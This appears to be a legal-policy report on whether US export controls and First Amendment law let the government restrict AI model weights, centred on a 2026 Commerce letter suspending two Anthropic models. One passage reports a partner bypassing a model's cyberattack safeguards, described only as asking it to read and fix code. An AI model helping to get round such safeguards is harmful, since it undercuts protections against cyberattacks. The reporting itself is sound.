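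This light treatment probably does little harm for a model on the level of Ergo. The gap in the rules matters more if the company's model is as good at exploiting software flaws as Anthropic's Mythos 5, yet such a model would be exempt from federal review because it is open.

Even if the White House ended the exemption, the company could decline to take part. If the company agreed, the NSA would learn of the model before publication, and hospitals, banks and software maintainers might get time to prepare. To prevent the release against the company's wishes, officials would need a different legal power, most likely export control, which the government has already used against a closed model.

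## Export controls and the meaning of "published"

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) set out which American goods, software and technology need a government licence to leave the country. BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, administers them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. In June 2026 Commerce used the regulations to cut off foreign users' access to two closed Anthropic models. Whether it could do the same to an open model depends largely on whether anyone has published the model yet, because the rules stop applying to most software and technology after publication.

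### How a licence requirement arises

Five terms explain most of the system:

- **Item.** An item is a physical good, a piece of software or "technology", which means information needed to develop, produce or use something else. The other rules apply only if the item is "subject to the EAR".
- **Export.** Sending or taking an item out of the United States is an export. The rules also cover re-exports from one foreign country to another and transfers within a foreign country.
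- **Deemed export.** Releasing technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. American citizens and lawful permanent residents are not foreign nationals for this purpose.
- **Classification number.** BIS keeps a list of sensitive items, each with a code. An exporter looks up the code and the destination to find out whether the shipment needs a licence.
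- **Licence.** A licence is permission for particular transactions. BIS can announce in advance that it will usually grant or usually refuse a certain kind of application, and can exempt some transactions altogether.

BIS can also require a licence for an item that is not on the list, because of who might use it or for what purpose. It can do this by sending an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that a named kind of transaction now needs a licence. The requirement applies immediately, without public consultation. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers, often before issuing a public rule.

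### What counts as published

Section 734.7 of the EAR generally excludes technology and software that anyone can obtain and pass on without restriction. The text, as reproduced on CustomsMobile, includes "posting on the Internet on sites available to the public". Stony Brook University's guide for researchers, *Publicly Available Information*, also lists libraries, unrestricted subscriptions and conferences open to the public.

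The exclusion makes practical sense because a licence is meant to keep an item away from certain people, which is pointless if they can already download it. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the exclusion reflects First Amendment values of free access to information.

Weights that anyone can download from Hugging Face fit this description well. The main doubt concerns models with restrictive licences. In 2024, Microsoft urged NTIA to match its definition of "widely available" models to the EAR's definition of "published", which Microsoft read as requiring a model to be freely and publicly available (Export Compliance Daily, *Commerce Hears Arguments Favoring and Against Export Controls on AI Models*, 2024). Amazon's licence for Ergo sets some conditions, but anyone may download the weights, so Ergo probably counts as published, though the effect of such licences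 appears to be untested.

The exclusion has exceptions. Some encryption software remains subject to the EAR after publication unless it meets further conditions. Certain files that a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool can use to make a gun also remain subject to the EAR. These exceptions show that BIS can keep control of a published file, at least on paper, by writing an exception into the regulations, but it has not written one for model weights.

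### The 2025 control on closed weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first put model weights on its control list in the last week of the Biden administration, through its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of the rule concerned chips, but it also created classification 4E091 for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations.

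Exporting such weights anywhere in the world would require a licence. BIS would normally refuse applications for most countries and approve them for 18 allies and partners, such as Britain, Japan and Germany. Companies based in those places could avoid the licence requirement if they met security conditions. The control also covered models trained abroad on advanced chips made with American technology. The rule added no new restrictions on using closed models through an API.

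BIS wanted to control weights because training them takes thousands of advanced chips, but a thief can copy the finished file and send it anywhere instantly. BIS warned that if a terrorist group obtained an advanced model's weights, the group could gain permanent access to everything the model could do.

That concern applies to open models too, but 4E091 exempted any weights that were "published" under section 734.7. BIS gave several reasons:

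- It knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations.
- The best open models were less capable than the best closed ones.
- Open weights helped small research groups study AI safety, and helped small companies build specialised products such as translation tools.
- Governments and independent researchers could examine open models for dangers.

BIS concluded that the benefits of letting developers publish weights without a licence outweighed the risks "for now". It said the government would keep monitoring open models, as NTIA had recommended.

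Under the rule, a company could also fine-tune a published model and keep the result private without coming under 4E091, provided the extra training used less than 2 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the computation needed to match the best published model, whichever was higher.

Publication by one developer could also exempt another developer's closed model from control. 4E091 exempted closed models trained with less computation than would be needed to match the best published model. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a weaker model when a stronger one was freely available. The exemption applied no matter who had published the stronger model, so a powerful Chinese release could have loosened the controls on American companies.

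### Why the rule is still on the books

In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with the Diffusion Rule, BIS announced that it was rescinding the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. BIS did not remove the rule from the Code of Federal Regulations, though the Harvard Law Review essay says that it rescinded the rule that month.

In its decision *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, found that the rule was still legally in effect as of 12 May 2026. Commerce told GAO that it had only begun the process of rescinding the rule. GAO also found that Commerce should have submitted to Congress its decision not to enforce the rule.

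BIS had not completed the formal rescission by mid-2026 but planned to do so by the end of September, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). It is unclear whether BIS met that target. The delay makes little difference to open models, because 4E091 exempts published weights whether or not BIS enforces it. For closed models, the delay meant that a control on weights was available when Commerce acted against Anthropic in June, but Commerce chose a different legal basis.

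### The letter to Anthropic

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that they were versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 lacked some of those safeguards, so Anthropic offered it to fewer customers.

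On the evening of 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence for any export or transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

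The letter relied on two provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the EAR allows BIS to require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

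Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone that night.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the problem was. According to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), an administration official said the government had asked Anthropic to pause the release and sent the letter only after that failed. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and he described the result as a working cyber weapon. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that the partner was reportedly Amazon.

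Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said the demonstration had turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Anthropic supported giving the government power to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

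More than 80 cybersecurity executives and specialists asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, pointed out that the government had not restricted other models on which the same technique worked. The government had also already clashed with Anthropic in February, when the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to allow certain military and surveillance uses of its models. None of this proves that the bypass was harmless or that the government acted out of hostility, but the letter contained no evidence that outsiders could use to check the government's case.

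### How the restrictions ended

In a letter of 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four representatives from both parties asked whether Commerce had followed the consultation and public notice steps that the Export Control Reform Act requires before identifying an emerging technology. They also asked whether open-weight models with similar abilities remained unrestricted.

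BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, later told a House committee that no review by other departments had been necessary, according to S&P Global (2026). He said that BIS does not necessarily consult them on "is informed" letters as it does on licence applications. This explanation may be enough for the military-intelligence provision, but it does not fully answer the representatives' question, which was about separate steps attached to the emerging-technology provision.

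On 23 June an Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, sued the government in Washington. Legion had built its product on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reported that Legion argued the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act and the emergency powers act that underlies many sanctions. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked the court to cancel the order and signalled it would seek an injunction.

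Commerce began to ease the licence requirement three days later. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported that a second letter from Lutnick let more than 100 companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 without a licence as "trusted partners". The exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on standards for its releases.

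On 30 June a third letter ended the licence requirement for both models, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The restrictions had lasted 18 days. Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic said it would give federal authorities future frontier models to test before release and work with other companies on a common scale for rating ways to bypass safeguards.

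Once the controls ended, Legion had much less to ask a court for, and no court appears to have ruled on whether the letter was lawful. BIS still treats the power as available. Kessler told the committee in July that companies now know the agency has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

### Is using a hosted model an export?

The letter's legality depends heavily on what Anthropic was supposedly exporting. Rozenshtein distinguished three possibilities: the weights, the model's answers, and access to the running model.

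The weights are the easiest part to fit under the EAR because they are the technology itself. But Anthropic's customers never receive them, so a control on weights alone would have affected foreign employees with access to the files but not people who only typed questions into Fable 5.

Unlike the weights, a model's answers reach the user, and some might themselves qualify as technology. If the model writes code for attacking computers, for example, that code may be information needed to use a controlled hacking tool. However, most answers have nothing to do with controlled items. The letter required a licence for the models as a whole, and Mayer Brown notes that it did not identify any controlled item that the models would help someone develop, produce or use.

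Commerce therefore needed the third theory, that letting a foreigner use the model counts as exporting it. The best argument for this is that people abroad can use a model's abilities without having its weights. A Chinese intelligence officer who uses an American model to find software flaws gains much of what the export rules are meant to deny. Foreign users can also distil a model, and Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese laboratories do this.

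BIS's past positions suggest otherwise. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it treated remote use of software as outside the export rules if the user did not receive the software's source code or underlying technology. Companies have relied on those opinions for years, and Mayer Brown found that they were still on the BIS website. BIS also explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology alone is not a release.

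The Harvard Law Review essay answers the distillation argument with an analogy to software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which a computer runs. An expert can sometimes work backwards from object code to something like the source, yet the EAR do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. The essay argues that the possibility of distillation should not be enough to create a deemed export either. The analogy is good but incomplete, because distillation aims to copy what a model can do, which does not require recovering its weights.

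The letter's geographical scope was another weakness. Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in a limited set of countries, but the letter covered every foreign person, including Canadians. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but found no precedent for such a broad restriction.

The Remote Access Security Act would settle part of the argument by amending the Export Control Reform Act so that BIS could regulate foreigners' remote access to items subject to the EAR. The House passed the bill in January 2026, and Mayer Brown still described it as pending at the end of June. Critics of the letter see the bill as evidence that BIS lacks this power now. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since Congress sometimes passes laws to confirm a power that an agency already claims.

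The bill would probably have little effect on open models. It covers remote access to items subject to the EAR, and published weights generally are not. An American cloud company serving Ergo to foreign customers therefore seems to fall outside the bill. A company serving its own private modification of Ergo might be covered, because the modified weights are unpublished.

### Could a letter stop an open release?

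If an American company planned to publish a strong model's weights and BIS sent it a letter like the one it sent Anthropic (case 1), both sides would have a serious argument. No court has ruled on such a letter.

BIS would first point out that the weights are still private when the letter arrives, so section 734.7 does not yet exclude them. Posting them on a public website would make the model itself available abroad. BIS would therefore not have to argue that remote use is an export, which was the hardest part of its case against Anthropic.

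The letter's worldwide scope would also be easier to defend for open weights. A company with a closed model can try to turn away users in China and Russia, but publishing weights makes them available to everyone, including those countries' intelligence services, so a licence requirement limited to a few countries would achieve nothing.

BIS could also argue that its 2025 exemption for open weights was a policy choice. The phrase "for now" suggests that the agency thought it could require a licence later. Kessler's remark about limiting the "dissemination" of models suggests the same, although his examples were closed models.

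The company would reply that publishing takes an item outside the EAR, so the EAR cannot require a licence to publish. Otherwise section 734.7 would protect people who download or share published material but not the person who published it. The section also treats algorithms and datasets as published before they are public, if their author submits them to a journal or an open conference intending them to become public. An upload to Hugging Face is not a submission of that kind, but the provision fits poorly with the idea that authors need permission to publish.

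BIS's record also helps the company. In the Diffusion Rule, the agency described not requiring a licence for open weights as "consistent with its general practice". When it wanted to keep control of published encryption software and gun files, it wrote exceptions into the regulations, and a private letter to one company is a weak substitute for such an exception.

The company seems to have the better argument under the current text, but BIS could change that text quickly. The Diffusion Rule took effect two days before it appeared in the Federal Register and four months before the deadline for comments. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use a temporary classification, 0Y521, to tell all developers which technical features concern it. For open models, BIS would probably also need to add an exception to section 734.7, because developers could otherwise avoid the control by publishing. Either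 step would raise First Amendment questions, because the government would be requiring permission to publish.

A letter with a weak legal basis might still keep a company from publishing its weights. If the company published before challenging the letter, it would risk criminal and civil penalties. If it sued first, the weights would stay private during the case, and open models are improving so quickly that the model could be outdated by the time the company won. Anthropic got its models back through negotiation, after making promises about future releases.

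Timing may be the greater obstacle for BIS. Its letter reached Anthropic three days after the launch, and Anthropic shut the models down within hours. If Fable 5 had been an open model, people around the world would have had three days to copy it. To prevent this copying, BIS would have to learn of an open release beforehand, but the August testing framework reportedly exempts American open models.

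A letter to an open developer would also contradict the administration's stated policy. Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025) reports that OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, opposed export controls on open-weight models in August 2025 and said that America should export the best ones. The developer of a model like Ergo is therefore unlikely to receive such a letter. The policy is less reassuring for a model far ahead of other open ones, because the administration had also promised a hands-off approach to closed models before it wrote to Anthropic.

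### Why the power largely lapses after publication

Ergo's weights are already public (case 2). If they count as published, they are no longer subject to the EAR. The classification list and the "is informed" power apply only to items subject to the EAR, so in that case BIS could not use an ordinary letter to make Amazon seek a licence for the same files.

The Harvard Law Review essay suggests that Anthropic might have invoked section 734.7 as well, because so many people had used Fable 5. That argument is much weaker for a closed model, since the public could use Fable 5 but could not obtain its weights.

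Amazon's unpublished training methods, a future version of Ergo, and private modifications of the current version could still be subject to the EAR. The status of private modifications is the least certain. The Diffusion Rule would have exempted modifications that involved only limited extra training, but BIS does not enforce that rule. BIS could also, in principle, set a different condition for one company through an "is informed" letter.

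Amazon could also agree to remove the files from its official pages, but a letter to Amazon would not bind people who already have copies. It is unclear whether weights would stop being "published" if every official source disappeared, though this hardly matters while other public sites offer them.

BIS could try to regain legal control by adding an exception for model weights, as it did for encryption software. It could then, in theory, require American websites to get a licence before making Ergo available to foreigners. Reddie observed in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) that nobody can contain the spread of weights in practice once they are public, and a new regulation would not change that. It would mainly restrict Americans who obey the law, while foreigners kept sharing the copies they already had.

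## Free-speech limits on forbidding publication or use

BIS could write an exception for model weights into its export rules, but a developer could challenge it under the First Amendment, which forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech". No court appears to have decided whether publishing weights is speech, and Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, calls the answer unclear. The closest precedents concern encryption programs, a tool for unlocking DVDs, files for printing guns, and an article about the hydrogen bomb.

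### How courts judge a restriction on speech

A court first asks whether the First Amendment covers the activity at all. If it does not, the government usually needs only a rational reason for its rule. If it does, the government may still restrict the activity, but it has to meet one of two higher standards:

- **Intermediate scrutiny** applies when a rule aims at something other than the message and burdens speech as a side effect. The rule must serve an important interest without restricting much more speech than that interest requires. Such rules often survive.
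- **Strict scrutiny** applies when a rule targets speech because of its content. The government needs a compelling interest and must have no less restrictive way to serve it. Few rules survive.

A ban on models that repeat Chinese propaganda would target content, so it would be harder to defend than a ban on models that can write working exploits, which the government could present as a rule about what a model file does.

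A prior restraint is an order or licensing rule that stops people from publishing, rather than punishing them afterwards. Courts presume that it is unconstitutional. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) divides prior restraints into two kinds. A classic prior restraint forbids publishing particular information, and the government must show that publication would pose a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. An administrative prior restraint requires people to get approval through a regular procedure. Courts accept this kind more readily. Under *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court case on film censorship, the procedure must include a quick decision and prompt review by a judge, and the censor must justify the ban.

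Penalties imposed after a model's weights are published come too late to retrieve the files. An effective rule therefore has to apply before publication, when First Amendment limits on the government are strictest.

### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979 a political magazine, The Progressive, planned to publish an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The article's author, Howard Morland, had no security clearance and used public sources and interviews. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, which treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret even if a private citizen works it out.

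In *United States v. Progressive*, a federal judge in Wisconsin ordered the magazine *The Progressive* not to publish an article while the case continued. He reasoned that wrongly allowing publication could contribute to nuclear war, whereas wrongly forbidding it would only curtail the magazine's freedom to publish. About six months later, a newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article.

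No appeals court ruled on the order, so it binds no other judge. It does show that a judge may stop the publication of technical information because of the danger alone. But the government was enforcing a law that Congress had written for nuclear secrets, and Congress has passed no such law for model weights. The way the case ended also suggests that if a Chinese developer published comparable weights, the government would have great difficulty justifying an order against an American developer.

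### When computer code counts as speech

Daniel Bernstein was a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley when he wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The government controlled the export of encryption, so he needed a licence to publish the program and a paper describing it. The State Department refused, and Bernstein sued.

In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for Bernstein in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*. It held that the licensing system was a prior restraint, because cryptographers use human-readable source code to express scientific ideas, and that the system lacked the safeguards *Freedman* requires. The panel gave no opinion on object code, so Mark and Scher overstate the ruling when they write that it found object code unprotected.

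The Ninth Circuit then agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion. It never issued another because the dispute became moot. *Bernstein* has no legal force today, although judges still cite its reasoning. This matters for open models because most leading American developers are based in California or Washington State, where the Ninth Circuit's rulings apply.

Peter Junger, a law professor, challenged the same export rules because he wanted to post encryption code on his website to show how computers work. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code. It compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. The court did not decide whether the export rules were valid and sent the case back for a lower court to apply intermediate scrutiny. *Junger* still binds federal courts in Kentucky,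 Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee.

*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) is less helpful to developers. Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, had posted a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The Second Circuit accepted that programmers can communicate through code, even object code, but upheld an order against posting the program. The law behind the order restricted the program because it could unlock DVDs, and the court held that this ability was not speech. *Corley* remains binding in New York, Connecticut and Vermont. Under its reasoning, a developer could persuade a court to treat weights as speech and still lose.

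### The gun files

The longest-running dispute concerns Defense Distributed, a Texas company that publishes files for making guns with a 3D printer. In 2013 the State Department told the company to take its files offline because of export controls. The company sued, and in 2016 the Fifth Circuit declined to suspend the restriction during the case. It reasoned that waiting would harm the company only temporarily, while files posted online would stay available permanently. The court did not decide whether the files were speech, and the government settled in 2018.

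New Jersey then made it a crime to distribute such files to people in the state who were not licensed gun manufacturers (*Is Code Protected Speech?*, 2026). Defense Distributed challenged that law too. On 12 February 2026, the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, ruled against the company in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026).

The court held that the First Amendment can cover code but does not cover "purely functional code with no expressive purpose, use, or intent". Judges must consider what kind of code it is, who is communicating with whom, how people use the code and what it conveys, if anything. The company had not explained what its files did or how they expressed ideas, and it had turned down a chance to do so. The court therefore dismissed the case without deciding whether gun files are speech.

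In its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), Defense Distributed asks the Supreme Court to overturn this ruling. It argues that the Third and Sixth Circuits disagree about when a court should consider what code does. In *Junger*, the Sixth Circuit accepted that code was speech and considered its function when weighing the government's reasons. The Third Circuit considers function at the start, so some code never receives protection.

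New Jersey at first waived its right to respond, but the justices asked it to, which suggests that at least one of them thought the petition worth examining. The Supreme Court's docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026) shows that the state filed its opposition on 25 November. If the justices take the case, their answer could largely determine how courts treat weights. But they could also decide only the petition's other question, whether the case belonged in Texas or New Jersey.

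### Whether weights are speech

A developer who claimed a constitutional right to publish weights would first have to show that weights communicate something to people. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that they generally do not. A programmer can quickly understand the few lines of code that create a small model, but even an expert cannot find meaning in the resulting numbers. The main purpose of weights is to make a computer do something.

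The developer could reply that people learn from weights by analysing them with software, much as they learn from a DNA sequence. AISI, for example, needs open weights for some of its safety research. Rozenshtein accepts that weights partly resemble scientific data, but says people mostly use them to run a model, not to study one. He also writes that courts have avoided treating object code as protected expression. However, the Third Circuit reads *Corley* as presuming that the First Amendment protects even object code when programmers use it to communicate. Still, experts can translate object code back into readable instructions far more completely than anyone can translate weights.

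The developer would also have to show that weights remain protected despite working like a machine. Rozenshtein and the Third Circuit both draw on law professor Orin Kerr's argument that robbing a bank is not speech just because it can teach someone how to rob one. The Third Circuit also compared code to aeronautical charts, which courts have treated as products even though they contain information.

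The Third Circuit's test depends on how people use the code, so a company that publishes weights mainly for customers to run would probably have a weak free-speech claim. A research group that releases its weights with the training code, data and a scientific paper would have a stronger claim. The Allen Institute's OLMo models fit that description better than Amazon's Ergo does. *Junger* is more favourable to all developers, but it concerned source code, and a court could decline to extend it to weights.

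Another argument relies on the rights of users. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) argues that AI outputs are speech, and the group says the public has a right to receive them. On that view, banning weights is like banning a printing press. Salib (2024) disagrees, arguing that an AI system has no constitutional rights and that its answers express neither the developer's ideas nor the user's. Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025), in *Intentionally Unintentional*, add that a model has no intention to communicate, so its outputs are not speech that users have a right to receive.

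These objections are more persuasive for a chatbot's unprompted opinions than for an essay someone writes with a model's help. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects text that people use a model to create. Rozenshtein concedes that a limit on weights could violate users' rights if it kept them from using models, but he points out that most people use hosted models and don't need the weights. This argument is weaker for a journalist who cannot send confidential notes to an outside company.

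Finally, the developer would need a court to apply a standard that the government could not meet. In *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, Paradis (2024) argues for strict scrutiny, the most demanding standard. He draws on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 case in which the Supreme Court gave First Amendment protection to social media companies' choices about which posts to display. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* predicts that courts will apply a more lenient standard, often intermediate scrutiny, to rules against hazardous model abilities.

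Strict scrutiny seems right for a rule about a model's political answers, and intermediate scrutiny for a rule based on measured hacking ability. A judge could also avoid the hardest question, whether weights are speech, by assuming that they are and asking whether the rule passes intermediate scrutiny. The Supreme Court took much the same approach in its TikTok decision.

### Foreign speech and the TikTok ruling

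A Chinese developer working in China has no First Amendment rights of its own, but Americans have a right to receive ideas from abroad. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court considered a law that made the Post Office hold foreign mail it judged to be communist propaganda until the addressee returned a card requesting it. Corliss Lamont sued after the Post Office held his copy of the Peking Review. The Court found even this small hurdle unconstitutional because people might be afraid to ask for the material.

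*Lamont* would most help Americans challenge a restriction on Chinese models if the government imposed it because of the models' political answers. Challengers could cite the Action Plan's instruction to study these models for Communist Party talking points as evidence of that motive. The ruling would help less against a rule aimed at security flaws. It also concerned a magazine, so challengers would still have to show that downloading weights is comparable to receiving a magazine.

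The government's best precedent is the TikTok ruling of January 2025. Congress had passed a law requiring the app's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell it or lose access to American platforms. The Nation (2025) noted that individual users did not face prosecution. The Supreme Court assumed that the First Amendment applied, used intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law because of the risk that China could obtain data about the app's 170 million American users. Techdirt's *In Upholding The TikTok Ban, SCOTUS Compromises* (2025) quotes the court's conclusion that Congress would have passed the law because of the data risk alone.

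That reasoning applies much better to a Chinese company's own app or API than to open weights. When an American company hosts Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own servers, Moonshot does not receive the customers' prompts. ByteDance could also keep TikTok available by selling it, but Moonshot has no comparable way to satisfy a ban on its published weights. The government would need a different justification and evidence to support it, such as evidence that a model has hidden flaws or that attackers can easily hijack it.

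Scholars also disagree about how far the ruling reaches. *Bigger than TikTok*, a law review article, finds that courts have no consistent framework for the speech rights of foreign-controlled organisations. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that the right to foreign ideas should extend to foreign communication platforms, possibly including AI platforms.

### The Berman Amendment

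The Berman Amendment of 1988, which Congress broadened in 1994, gives foreign material some statutory protection. It bars the president from using the emergency economic powers behind many sanctions to regulate or prohibit, even indirectly, the import or export of "information or informational materials". The law applies whatever the format or means of transmission, and its examples include publications, films, photographs and CD-ROMs.

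This protection has already helped block one attempt to ban a Chinese technology product. In 2020 Trump tried to use emergency powers against TikTok, and two federal judges blocked the restrictions, partly because the app carried informational materials such as videos. The 2024 law avoided this problem because Congress passed it as a separate statute.

It is uncertain whether weights count as informational materials. The amendment's wording is broad, so a court could decide that it covers weights without deciding that the First Amendment does. But its examples are mostly things people read, watch or listen to, and the government could argue that weights are more like industrial equipment. The Legion lawsuit over Fable 5 raised the amendment, and according to the Harvard Law Review essay, the model and its outputs arguably qualify.

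The claim looks stronger for published weights than for access to Fable 5, because the Treasury's sanctions rules exempt materials that already exist. A finished file fits that description better than answers a model has not yet generated. But the amendment would not stop Congress from passing a new law on Chinese models, and it does not limit ordinary export controls under the Export Control Reform Act.

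### Stopping an American developer from publishing

If an American company is about to publish a strong model's weights (case 1), a letter from BIS would be the government instrument most vulnerable in court. The letter to Anthropic gave no reasons and set no deadline for a final decision. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts BIS's decisions from much of ordinary judicial review. A court that treated weights as speech would probably find the procedural safeguards inadequate, as the *Bernstein* panel did with the encryption rules. The panel's opinion is no longer law, but the *Freedman* decision it relied on still is.

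A licensing law would have better prospects, especially if it covered only models above a measured level of hacking ability and gave developers a quick decision and access to a judge. Mark and Scher think courts would probably allow such a system, though they warn that Congress would have to authorise it. Vagle recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system, even though it is unclear whether the Amendment covers weights. That is sensible, because a short deadline and a right of appeal would be a small burden on the government compared with losing the whole system in court. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, is less optimistic and sees only a narrow path for federal rules after a series of Supreme Court decisions. The MONITOR Act's approval requirement would test these views.

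Under intermediate scrutiny, the result would depend partly on marginal risk. The government would have to show that its restriction actually reduced a danger, which would be much harder for a model like Ergo than for one like Mythos 5. A law that required officials to compare each model with the open models already available would therefore be easier to defend than a law that covered every open release.

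The government might also win the early stage of a case even if its legal position is weak. A judge who followed the Fifth Circuit's 2016 reasoning would keep the weights private during the lawsuit, and the model might be outdated by the time the lawsuit ended.

### Restricting a Chinese model on American servers

An American hosting provider that serves a Chinese developer's weights (case 3) could rely on its own free-speech rights and those of its customers. A sanctions order against hosting would be open to challenge under both the Berman Amendment and the First Amendment. A new act of Congress would not be constrained by the Berman Amendment, and its defenders could cite the TikTok ruling, but its sponsors would need evidence of a danger that remained when the model ran on American servers.

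A rule on how providers operate would be easier to defend than a ban on publication or use. The government could require every host to protect customer data and test for hijacking, regardless of where the model came from. This would regulate a business practice and leave the weights available. The Atlantic Council makes a similar argument against a ban on Chinese open models, urging the government to regulate conduct instead of code.

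Requiring developers to disclose information carries more First Amendment risk than requiring them to secure their servers, because disclosure rules compel speech. xAI is challenging AB 2013, a California law that makes developers publish information about their training data. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law but saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, according to the Institute for Law & AI. The case is now on appeal.

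Limits on the government's own use are the safest from free-speech challenges. In 2022 Congress banned TikTok from federal devices, and most state legislatures did the same for state devices, as Lawfare reported. A federal judge upheld Texas's version in 2023, even though it stopped professors at public universities from using the app on state equipment. Montana tried to ban TikTok throughout the state, with fines of $10,000 each time a user opened the app or could download it. Another federal judge blocked that law before it took effect. By the same logic, an agency may decline to buy or run a Chinese model, though it may not use its contracts to punish a supplier for unrelated speech.

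A general ban on posting or downloading weights would be the most vulnerable to a free-speech challenge. It would apply to researchers as well as people who want to misuse a model, and to private computers as well as commercial services. The TikTok law, by contrast, imposed duties on companies. To defend a download ban, the government would also have to explain why it needed to punish individual users when it could regulate the businesses that host models for them.

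## Restricting Chinese open models in the American market

Americans may still download Chinese weights, and Congress has not adopted an early proposal by Senator Josh Hawley that would have effectively banned them. Officials who want fewer Chinese models in use have mostly looked for ways to act on companies, either by penalising the Chinese developer or by putting conditions on the American businesses that host and build on its models. They most often threaten to put a developer on the Entity List, which restricts the use of a published model much less than people tend to assume.

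### What the Entity List forbids

The Entity List names foreign organisations that the government considers a risk to American security or foreign policy. Anyone sending a listed organisation an item subject to the EAR, such as an advanced chip or unpublished technical data, generally needs a licence from BIS. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) calls the list a "soft blacklist" because these licences are hard to get.

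The Entity List's licence requirement covers only what is sent to a listed organisation, and downloading a listed developer's published weights doesn't involve sending it anything that needs a licence. Zhipu (Z.ai) has been on the list since January 2025, but Americans can still download its GLM-5.3, run it and sell products based on it.

Under the current rules, listing Chinese laboratories would not cut off U.S. access to their published weights. Some officials may believe it would, and Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that listing would "effectively cut off U.S. access without a license". Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* calls the idea of using export controls against imports "puzzling".

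Listing has indirect effects. An American host would need a licence to send Zhipu unpublished code that makes GLM run faster, or its own private version of the model. Company lawyers may advise against any connection with a blacklisted firm, even a lawful one. A listed developer also finds it harder to buy chips for its next model, though Zhipu published GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 after more than a year on the list.

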